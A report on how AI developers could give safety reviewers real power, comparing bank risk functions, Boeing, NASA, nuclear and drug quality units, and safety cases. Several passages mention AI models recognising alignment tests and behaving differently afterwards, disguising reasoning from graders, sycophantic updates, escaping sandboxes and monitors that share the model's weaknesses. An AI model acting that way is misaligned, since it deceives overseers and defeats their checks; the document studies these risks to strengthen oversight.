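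Congress could also weaken the protection that already exists. A House draft would replace SB 53, California's frontier safety law, with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft that would override most of the main state AI laws, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. If either proposal removed SB 53's whistleblower rules without an equivalent replacement, safety staff in California would have less protection.

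### Does protection bring problems to light sooner?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their duties change significantly. The figure probably overstates the danger of an ordinary report, because employees whose managers listen rarely become named whistleblowers in a public scandal.

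Dyck and colleagues also found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. In healthcare, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. SB 53 offers no such reward, and an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares may have more to lose than most healthcare workers.

Organisations with hotlines seem to detect fraud earlier. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 2,110 cases from its members for *Occupational Fraud 2022*. Frauds typically lasted 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 18 months at those without. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million internal reports from over 900 American public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller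 fines, which suggests that heavy use of a hotline is often a good sign.

Like the studies of internal audit, neither study shows that the hotline itself caused the difference. Fraud is also easier to report than a disputed safety judgement. An accountant who finds a false invoice can convince an investigator by showing it to them, but a researcher who rightly thinks a model has become too hard to monitor may not convince anyone.

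### Being heard and being able to stop a launch

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to New York Times reporting that the House Democrats cite. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Even if the two employees felt free to speak and nobody punished them for it, their warning didn't prevent the breach.

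SB 53 requires a large developer to tell an employee what it has done about their report, but not to delay a launch while it investigates. The developer has to update its directors only once a quarter, and major releases come almost as often. If an employee reports a concern just after one update, the directors may not hear about it until the model is already in use. The temporary hold described earlier would give a formal objection more force, as long as the reviewer who requests it is protected from retaliation.

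Staff have some informal power. Wiblin argues AI companies fear losing talented people who conclude their employer is behaving badly. The petition to slow frontier AI development had 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, and Altman later endorsed the idea, though only after the Hugging Face attack and a much-publicised resignation at Anthropic. A company can't easily fire 394 people, but only one or two may raise a concern about a single classifier two days before launch.

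## Did separate risk functions make banks safer?

Banks have employed separate risk staff for decades, and some banks have still lost billions of dollars. Their record is the best available test of whether employing people to question their colleagues' plans makes a company safer. It is unusually well documented because large losses tend to lead to long investigations.

### What US regulators asked for

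In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks how to manage the risk that their models are wrong. A model here means a quantitative method, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. In the guidance, known as SR 11-7, the agencies asked for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

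Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the model's developers and don't lose pay for finding fault. They need enough technical skill to criticise the model. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7, which banks and their service providers had relied on heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge by people who should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But the agencies now write that good validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather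 than on organizational structure", and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They are right that a separate department can do a careless review, but an examiner can check a reporting line in an afternoon and would have to redo some of the work to check its rigour.

The new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies consider too novel and fast-changing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a plan to ask for comments on how banks use them. Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, as long as it warns the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers extra controls.

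The OCC's "heightened standards" for large banks are stricter about structure. OCC (2025) traces them to a programme that the agency started in 2010 and formalised in 2014. The standards divide a bank into front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit. Front-line units take risks and are accountable for them. Independent risk managers set policies and monitor the front line, and no front-line executive may oversee them. The board approves the hiring, removal and pay of the head of independent risk management. Internal auditors check whether everyone else follows the rules.

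The provision on disagreements would be particularly useful at an AI developer. Risk managers must tell the chief executive and the board about significant cases where they assess a risk differently from a front-line unit. If they disagree with the chief executive, they must tell the board. Directors therefore hear about important disagreements routinely, without anyone needing the courage to complain.

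The OCC has proposed raising the threshold for the standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The agency would still be able to apply them to a smaller bank it considered highly complex or unusually risky.

### Strong risk departments and bad days

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It scored the strength of each company's risk function for each year from 1994 to 2009. The score reflected whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether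 any of its independent members had worked in finance.

The researchers measured a bank's risk each year by averaging its shares' losses on the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days. The average loss was 4.7%. If a bank's score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average bank and one in the top sixth), its losses on such days in the following year were 5.4% smaller, which would reduce a 4.7% loss to about 4.4%. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%, which would bring the loss down to about 4.1%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the 2007–08 crisis had losses 10.64% smaller during it. These reductions are useful, but they don't rule out disastrous losses.

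Cautious banks may both hire strong risk managers and take fewer risks, in which case the risk managers may have made no difference. Some of the study's evidence fits this. Banks that had especially bad days during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. These banks seem to have remained more willing to take risks.

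Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant appetite for risk. But a new chief executive might cut risky trading and promote the risk officer in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that those banks' decisions shouldn't directly affect the bank's own risk years later. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower risk.

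This test helps but isn't decisive, because banks of similar size often have similar businesses and regulators, so their risks may move together for other reasons. In the test covering 2001 to 2010, the other banks' changes were also a slightly weak predictor of a bank's own score. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, was 9.24, and economists commonly look for at least 10. The researchers claim only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result, which seems fair.

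They also couldn't tell which part of the score mattered. When they measured the risk officer's power and the board's oversight separately, and compared each bank with itself over time, neither was significantly linked to the size of the bank's worst losses. In the crisis years, smaller losses were linked mainly to better board oversight.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked at whom the risk officer reports to. Their main sample was 372 American banks, whose shares lost 38% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Shares in banks that had the risk officer on the executive board, or had a dedicated risk committee, did no better. But shares in banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors did significantly better than those of other banks, and shares in banks whose risk officer reported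 to the chief executive did significantly worse.

This result depends on very few banks, which weakens it as evidence that an AI developer's safety officer should report to the board. Aebi and colleagues had data on reporting lines for only 85 banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. If two of the seven had avoided bad mortgages for an unrelated reason, the result could have looked quite different. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out hidden differences between the banks.

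The two studies also disagree about expertise. Ellul and Yerramilli count financial experience on the risk committee as a strength, while Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance did worse, if anything. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, concludes from the wider evidence that a strong risk function can restrain extreme losses if it fits the bank's business model and culture, but neither of the two studies could observe culture directly.

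### The London Whale

A score for a whole bank can also hide a weak risk team in one division. JPMorgan Chase came through the 2008 crisis with a reputation for good risk management. In 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that a small London team traded for its Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. A US Senate subcommittee and a task force of JPMorgan's managers both published investigations in 2013.

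The traders, in the first line, saw the losses earliest and understated them. JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for the first quarter by $459 million.

The office's second-line risk managers could see that it was exceeding its limits. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches in the first four months of 2012. In January, the office pushed the bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, and the office then adopted a new model that roughly halved its own estimate. In late February, a different measure showed that the trades could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's senior risk manager dismissed the numbers as "garbage", but the estimate turned out to be very close to the actual loss.

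JPMorgan's task force found that staff ran the new value-at-risk model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is 40% of the average but only 20% of the sum. The error therefore halved the measured movements and made the trades look safer. A separate review group had approved the model. The task force thought the group might have hurried because the office wanted to get back under its limit.

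The task force found that the office's risk managers, though formally part of an independent function, lacked the standing to restrain the traders. It also found that the office's risk committee met rarely and had no regular members from outside the office. SR 11-7 had been in force for less than a year, and the model review failed because the reviewers lacked sufficient influence and incentives, even though the bank could afford any expert it wanted.

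### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Nine years later, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, defaulted. The bank's board commissioned a law firm to investigate, and Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents and other records.

Archegos mostly used swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares without owning them. It deposited collateral, called margin, to protect Credit Suisse in case Archegos couldn't pay. In 2019, Credit Suisse cut the margin on these swaps from 15–25% to 7.5%, and fixed the amount in dollars when each swap began. If $100 million of shares doubled in price, the bank would still hold only $7.5 million of initial margin against a $200 million position, or 3.75%. Credit Suisse could demand more margin at any time, but it feared losing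 the client.

| Who | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First line: the risk unit inside the trading business | Repeated breaches of limits, and a calculation in February 2021 that existing rules would require $3 billion more margin | Its head asked for gentler rules, which required $1.3 billion |
| Second line: credit risk staff | Potential exposure more than 25 times the limit in August 2020 | Raised concerns, but accepted a softer stress test and later raised the limits |
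| A committee of senior investment bank executives | Archegos's outsized positions, in September 2020 and March 2021 | Set no deadline at the first meeting |
| Third line: internal audit | The causes of a similar $214 million loss on another fund | Its review led to the creation of the committee |
| The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer | Nothing that either could recall until 24 March 2021, two days before the default | By then, Archegos had run out of cash |

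The stress test estimated what the bank would lose if markets fell sharply and Archegos couldn't pay. In July 2020, the estimate was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. The business argued for replacing the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with a milder one called "Bad Week", because Archegos's shares were in large companies and easy to sell. The second line agreed. Even on the milder test, the estimated loss in September was nearly twice the limit.

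Another measure, potential exposure, produced the most alarming numbers, but staff in both lines had doubted it since the bank changed how it was calculated in January 2020. The bank needed either to find a better measure or, if the existing one was sound, to reduce the exposure. But Archegos stayed on the list of breaches for much of the year.

One credit risk analyst told his supervisor that the trading business's first-line risk unit was short of staff and that "a salesperson learning the role" now ran it. The new head had managed sales to Archegos. The supervisor agreed that the unit wasn't managing Archegos properly, but when they followed up, the unit said it was making progress.

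The second line gradually came to make the business's arguments. In the autumn of 2020, credit risk staff supported temporarily raising the stress loss that one of the bank's British companies would tolerate, warning that a sudden demand for margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". In January 2021, they downgraded Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed at most $10 million for a fund with the new rating.

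They did push for more margin in February, suggesting another $1 billion. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and asked Archegos for $750 million instead. Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of which it already had at the bank.

By then, credit risk staff also had something close to a veto, because payments to Archegos needed explicit approval from both the business and the risk function. Between 11 and 19 March, Archegos asked for $2.4 billion of its excess margin, and both approved all of it. The bank may have had little legal right to refuse. Still, the case shows how a veto can fail. The risk staff could object at the last moment, but they had already lost the arguments that would have made an objection useful.

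The investigators concluded that the bank had enough controls and that its systems had identified the risks. They blamed staff for ignoring the warnings and for being unwilling to argue or take serious problems to more senior people. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank punished 23 people, including nine executives it removed, and recovered about $70 million in pay, a little over 1% of the loss.

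### Add another line, or name a person?

In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* that the three lines gave banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibility had become blurred, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. The Credit Suisse case fits this criticism well, because two lines were responsible for watching the same client and each could point to the other's approval.

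In their 2015 paper, Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line made up of external auditors and bank supervisors, who would regularly exchange information with internal audit. They don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, and they can compare banks. But they see much less of the daily business, and adding a line gives everyone else another reason to assume that somebody will catch the problem.

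Regulators did receive some information about risks like those at Credit Suisse. American rules require swap dealers to file quarterly reports on their risk exposure, which the dealer's board or chief executive must review. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* notes that the commissioned report doesn't mention this duty, and that it isn't known who was responsible for the reports. David Mathers, the bank's chief financial officer, was also chief executive of the two companies that held the Archegos trades. The article argues that if he had reviewed the reports, he might have raised the breaches with the group's risk committee, on which he sat.

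The UK's Senior Managers Regime is meant to prevent this sort of uncertainty. It grew out of the Commission's work and has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the bank gives to regulators. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original legislation required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament removed that requirement in May 2016, so regulators now have to prove that the manager didn't take them.

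One case under the regime resembles a rushed AI launch. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready.

Personal liability gives a risk owner a reason to want honest challenge, because a reviewer who finds a flaw early may save her from a fine. It also gives her a reason to collect reassuring documents. Fines that come five years late probably deter less than quick ones. For an AI developer, the regime's most useful feature may also be the least expensive, a short document that lists who is responsible for what. With such a document, a regulator investigating the Hugging Face attack would have known whom to ask about the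 test environment. But it wouldn't have given OpenAI's on-call staff the power to stop the test.

### When challenge worked

Some challenges succeeded even at Credit Suisse. The swap desk repeatedly refused to trade certain shares with Archegos at the existing margins, and in the two weeks before the default the bank set an average margin of 21.2% on new positions. The desk could block these trades without persuading a committee, because they couldn't happen without the desk. Older positions could stay in place unless someone acted, and on 12 March the bank renewed $13 billion of them for two years, mostly at a 7.5% margin and apparently by mistake.

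Goldman Sachs had a bigger success before the financial crisis. According to a 2009 article in The New York Times Magazine, its mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row in December 2006. The finance chief, David Viniar, called a meeting of traders and risk managers, who went through the positions and decided to reduce the bank's exposure to mortgages. The traders, who could sell the positions, were there with the people who were worried, and a senior executive wanted an answer. By contrast, when Credit Suisse's committee first discussed Archegos, the bank hadn't invited either head of the business that dealt with it.

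The failures suggest that breaching a limit should automatically trigger a consequence. At JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, a breach usually led to a negotiation, during which the business could keep trading. If a breach had stopped new trades until a senior executive outside the business approved them, the business would have had a reason to resolve it quickly. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an agent unless they can show an alert is false applies the same idea. The business also shouldn't be able to choose an easier test after failing the first one.

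Goldman could see from daily market prices that something was going wrong while its losses were still small. An AI developer has no daily price for the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon, so it has to rely on tests and monitoring. If the team that wants to launch the model controls those, the reviewers may never get a warning.

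## What carries over from aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and drug making?

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should operate more like nuclear plants and busy airports. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework. He wants developers to plan so carefully that an ordinary human error can't cause a disaster. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as saying that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

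People in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and drug manufacturing learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, some of which happened even though independent reviewers were already in place. Each industry gives reviewers a different kind of power, and each has a well-documented case that tested that power.

### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. The FAA sets the design standards and decides which checks to do itself. For the rest, a unit of Boeing employees examines designs and test results, and certifies on the FAA's behalf that the designs meet the standards. The FAA supervises the unit. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they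 dealt with the agency directly. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had originally planned for MCAS to move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA certification engineers didn't know. An international team of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

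Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about a simulator test whose result the pilot judged catastrophic, but investigators for the House transportation committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. According to the investigators' 2020 report, the Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, while pilots were usually assumed to respond within about four. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

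Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who joins the unit and by forbidding managers to interfere with its work. It also set up an expert panel, which found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

The representatives had legal authority, a detailed rulebook and a regulator to call, but Boeing still controlled their careers.

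### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. NASA's requirements didn't allow the fuel tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle. But foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove it was safe.

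The board urged NASA to create an independent technical authority. It would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting one of them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

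NASA built a weaker system. At first it gave senior engineers warrants to act for the agency's chief engineer on particular systems. Within about two years, it had replaced the warrants with a system that worked through the engineering, safety and medical staff at its field centres. These staff don't report to the managers of the programmes they check, but those managers still make most decisions. When lives are at risk, the technical authorities among these staff must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will face it must consent, and the programme manager must formally accept it.

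Anyone who disagrees can take the matter as high as the head of NASA. Under the agency's rules, the work should wait in the meantime if possible, but a manager may go ahead at risk after informing the next level up. AI developers' policies often don't specify whether work should wait while a disagreement is resolved.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who headed the agency, overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station, so the launch risked the vehicle rather than the crew. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record, and because the crew had this refuge, they didn't take the matter further. Discovery flew in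 July and landed safely.

The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, since risky flights usually land safely. But anyone can see who objected, who decided, and what he relied on. OpenAI's public account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update includes none of this information.

In February 2009, NASA's managers delayed another shuttle flight. A valve had broken on an earlier mission, and after a review of nearly 14 hours they still didn't understand the problem well enough to launch. The shuttle flew the next month, after more tests. By then, they seem to have again accepted that someone had to show the shuttle was safe before it flew.

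### Nuclear quality staff and visiting peers

In 1970, American nuclear regulators adopted quality rules known as Appendix B (to part 50 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The rules require a plant's quality staff to have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and check that they are carried out. These staff must report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when either conflicts with safety. The rules apply from design and construction onwards.

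Plants also review each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches people work and inspects equipment, and the institute grades the plant confidentially. A bad grade embarrasses the utility's chief executive in front of his peers and can raise the plant's insurance costs.

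None of this caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, until March 2002, when workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining was holding back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun losing its cooling water.

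Warning signs had appeared for years. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid in several refuelling shutdowns but hadn't removed them all. Rust particles in the air clogged filters so quickly that workers had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. The owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to clean and inspect. The quality staff had the independence that Appendix B requires, at least on paper, but they didn't make the company deal with the problem.

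The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also hesitated. In 2001 it asked plants of this type to check for cracks by the end of the year, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The commission's inspector general found that the commission had agreed largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The plant then stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy hundreds of millions of dollars.

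Inspectors and visiting peers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant relied heavily on what its staff recorded, and the staff had become used to the rust. The problem could therefore persist without anyone outside the plant overruling an objector.

### The power to reject a batch

An American drug factory must have a quality unit with the power to approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished batch. The rule, 21 CFR 211.22, also gives the unit authority to review production records and responsibility for approving procedures that could affect a drug's purity or strength. A finished batch stays in quarantine until the unit releases it, so the drug doesn't ship if nobody makes a decision, whereas the old Archegos trades at Credit Suisse continued if nobody acted.

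The law also protects the quality unit from the argument that the product is probably fine, which reviewers elsewhere often hear. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules is legally "adulterated" even if nobody can find anything wrong with it.

Contamination at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, tested these arrangements in 2021. The factory was making ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca Covid vaccines, and material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch large enough for up to 15 million doses. Johnson & Johnson's tests found the contamination, and none of the batch reached patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't yet authorised the factory to supply vaccine to the public, which was a further reason to hold its output.

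Emergent's own quality system performed much worse. FDA inspectors found that the company hadn't properly investigated the contamination. Congressional investigators later reported that staff had removed tags marking possible quality problems from containers before an FDA visit, and that the factory's failures led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. The factory's quality unit had all the legal power it needed, but the bad batch was stopped because a customer also checked it in its own laboratory.

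### Four conditions for effective independence

The four cases suggest that a reviewer needs an agreed standard to check against, power to stop the work, expertise from outside the production line, and a regulator who will support a refusal.

| Case | Agreed standard | Power to stop work | Expertise outside production | Regulator behind the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Detailed design rules, with a poor assumption about pilots | Representatives could refuse to sign | Skilled, but Boeing controlled their careers | Yes, but it didn't know enough about MCAS |
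| NASA, 2006 | Clear limits on foam, which NASA had long waived | Technical authorities could object, and the head of NASA could overrule them | Yes | None, since NASA supervises itself |
| Davis-Besse | Detailed rules on leaks and corrosion | Quality staff could raise problems, and the regulator could order a shutdown | Yes, but visitors relied on the plant's records | Yes, but it agreed to wait |
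| Emergent | A written specification for each batch | The quality unit and the customer could both reject | The customer's laboratory | Yes, and it hadn't yet authorised the factory |

These cases are famous, so they aren't a fair sample. Congress rarely investigates when a quality unit rejects a bad batch, so the cases can't show how many accidents independent reviewers prevent. But having all four conditions on paper isn't enough, since Boeing and Davis-Besse nearly had all four. At both, the reviewers or the regulator lacked a fact that somebody at the company knew or could easily have found out.

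Frontier AI falls short on the first condition more than on any other. A drug tester can measure whether a batch contains the wrong virus, but an AI reviewer has no comparable specification for deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the test in OpenAI's framework. Narrow standards are possible, since anyone competent can check whether a sandbox blocks internet access or whether a log is complete. According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it only writes down what the three companies already do, reviewers will have a standard, but one that rarely gives them grounds to stop anything.

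Developers could immediately grant someone the power to stop work. Giving that power legal force is harder, but it matters because a chief executive who grants the power can also revoke it. The head of a drug company can replace a quality manager who won't approve a batch, but still can't lawfully sell it without the quality unit's approval.

Expertise is scarce because the people who best understand a frontier model mostly work for the company that built it. The FAA delegates to Boeing for the same reason. Embedded outside evaluators help, but there are few of them. Robinson's suggestion would add people with different expertise, which makes sense for jobs that don't depend on the inner workings of a model. A nuclear operations manager would know how to run a shift handover, decide who may restart equipment after an alarm, and stop people from getting used to a warning. OpenAI could have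 used that knowledge in June and July 2026, but it wouldn't help her tell whether a model was deceiving its testers.

Companies don't need approval from any American agency to train or release a frontier model, so an AI reviewer who refuses to sign off on one can at most hope that her board will support her.

### Models that change within weeks

Regulators can spend years on an airliner design because it can stay in service for decades. AI developers update their models every few weeks. Drug manufacturing seems closer to that pace, since a factory makes many batches a year, but a drug company tries to make each batch identical to the last, whereas an AI developer usually wants the new version to do something the old one couldn't. The old tests may therefore do little to measure the new risks.

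Drug regulation has separate rules for intended changes to how an approved drug is made. A company needs the FDA's permission before making a major change. It must notify the agency of a moderate change, sometimes 30 days before selling the product, and can list minor changes in an annual report.

AI developers could sort their changes in the same way. A new model, a new ability to use the internet, or the removal of a safeguard would need full review. A team that wanted to move a classifier's cut-off would notify the reviewers, who would have a fixed time to object. A cosmetic fix would only go into a log, where auditors could check that it was cosmetic. But a change in training can look minor and still alter behaviour a great deal, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did, so test results should be able to move a change into a higher category, whatever the team called it.

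Aviation has had trouble with these categories too. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and avoided emphasising MCAS as a new function partly because doing so might have required more certification work and pilot training. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model raises the same problem.

### Risk that begins before launch

A frontier model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas an aircraft can't harm passengers while it is still a drawing, nor a drug harm patients while it is still in quarantine. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A safety check made only at public launch would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

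Nuclear power is the closest match, because its quality rules apply from the design stage and a reactor is dangerous as soon as operators start it up, even if nobody buys the electricity. The AI equivalent would be to require independent approval before a large training run begins, and again before staff give the model new tools. Before training, the reviewer would have less evidence than at launch, because there would be no model to test yet. She would instead have to judge the sandbox, the monitoring and the plan for stopping the run, which is where existing engineering standards help most.

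### Safety cases

Developers hope to bring this evidence together in a safety case. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines one as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers could use safety cases to justify developing or deploying a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with the methods of safety-critical industries and traces the first formal safety case to British nuclear power in 1965.

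A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that somebody can test. For a training run, the top claim might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. It could rest on three others:

1. The model can't leave its sandbox. The evidence might be that a strong model tried for a week and failed.
2. If it does leave, monitors will raise an alert within 30 minutes. The evidence might be surprise drills.
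3. After an alert, staff can stop the model before it does serious damage. The evidence might be timed stops, and an estimate of how much damage the model could do in the meantime.

A reviewer can then challenge each part. She might ask whether the strong model had information about every shared service, or whether the people on call can stop the run without permission. In July 2026, nobody at OpenAI would have known the answers to some of these questions.

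*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that control measures would stop it. If the system is both capable and hard to control, the developer can argue that it is trustworthy. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. The arguments get harder to check in roughly that order. Someone can test whether a weak model fails at hacking, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a strong one is trustworthy.

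The second kind of argument usually depends on having several layers of protection, which is also what Robinson wants. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have learned to be careful with the arithmetic. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, and independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But layers often share a weakness. A simple correction, called the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once. With *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all fail is about

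βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables every layer (β = 10%), three layers that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together about once in a thousand times. That is a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth layer would barely reduce the risk, because almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

OpenAI describes its protections as defence in depth, in which one layer can catch what another misses. But AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the model they check, or all depend on it writing down its reasoning, so β, the share of failures with a common cause, may be large. Nobody has published an estimate of it. A reviewer should therefore worry more about a safety case that multiplies the monitors' failure rates together than about one whose developer admits it can't calculate the total.

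### Robinson and OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, a few days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its initial guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", as The Indian Express reported. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

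Many of the recommendations are specific enough to check. Developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise that reasoning. They should test every service the model could reach during training. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. That last measure is a good idea, but the companies haven't agreed on the level.

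OpenAI is right about complexity. An aircraft engineer can add up the known failure rates of pumps and valves, which work the same way whether or not they are being inspected. Robinson himself warned, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, that AI models may recognise an alignment test, perform well in it, and behave differently afterwards. Nuclear experts have no ready-made solution to this problem.

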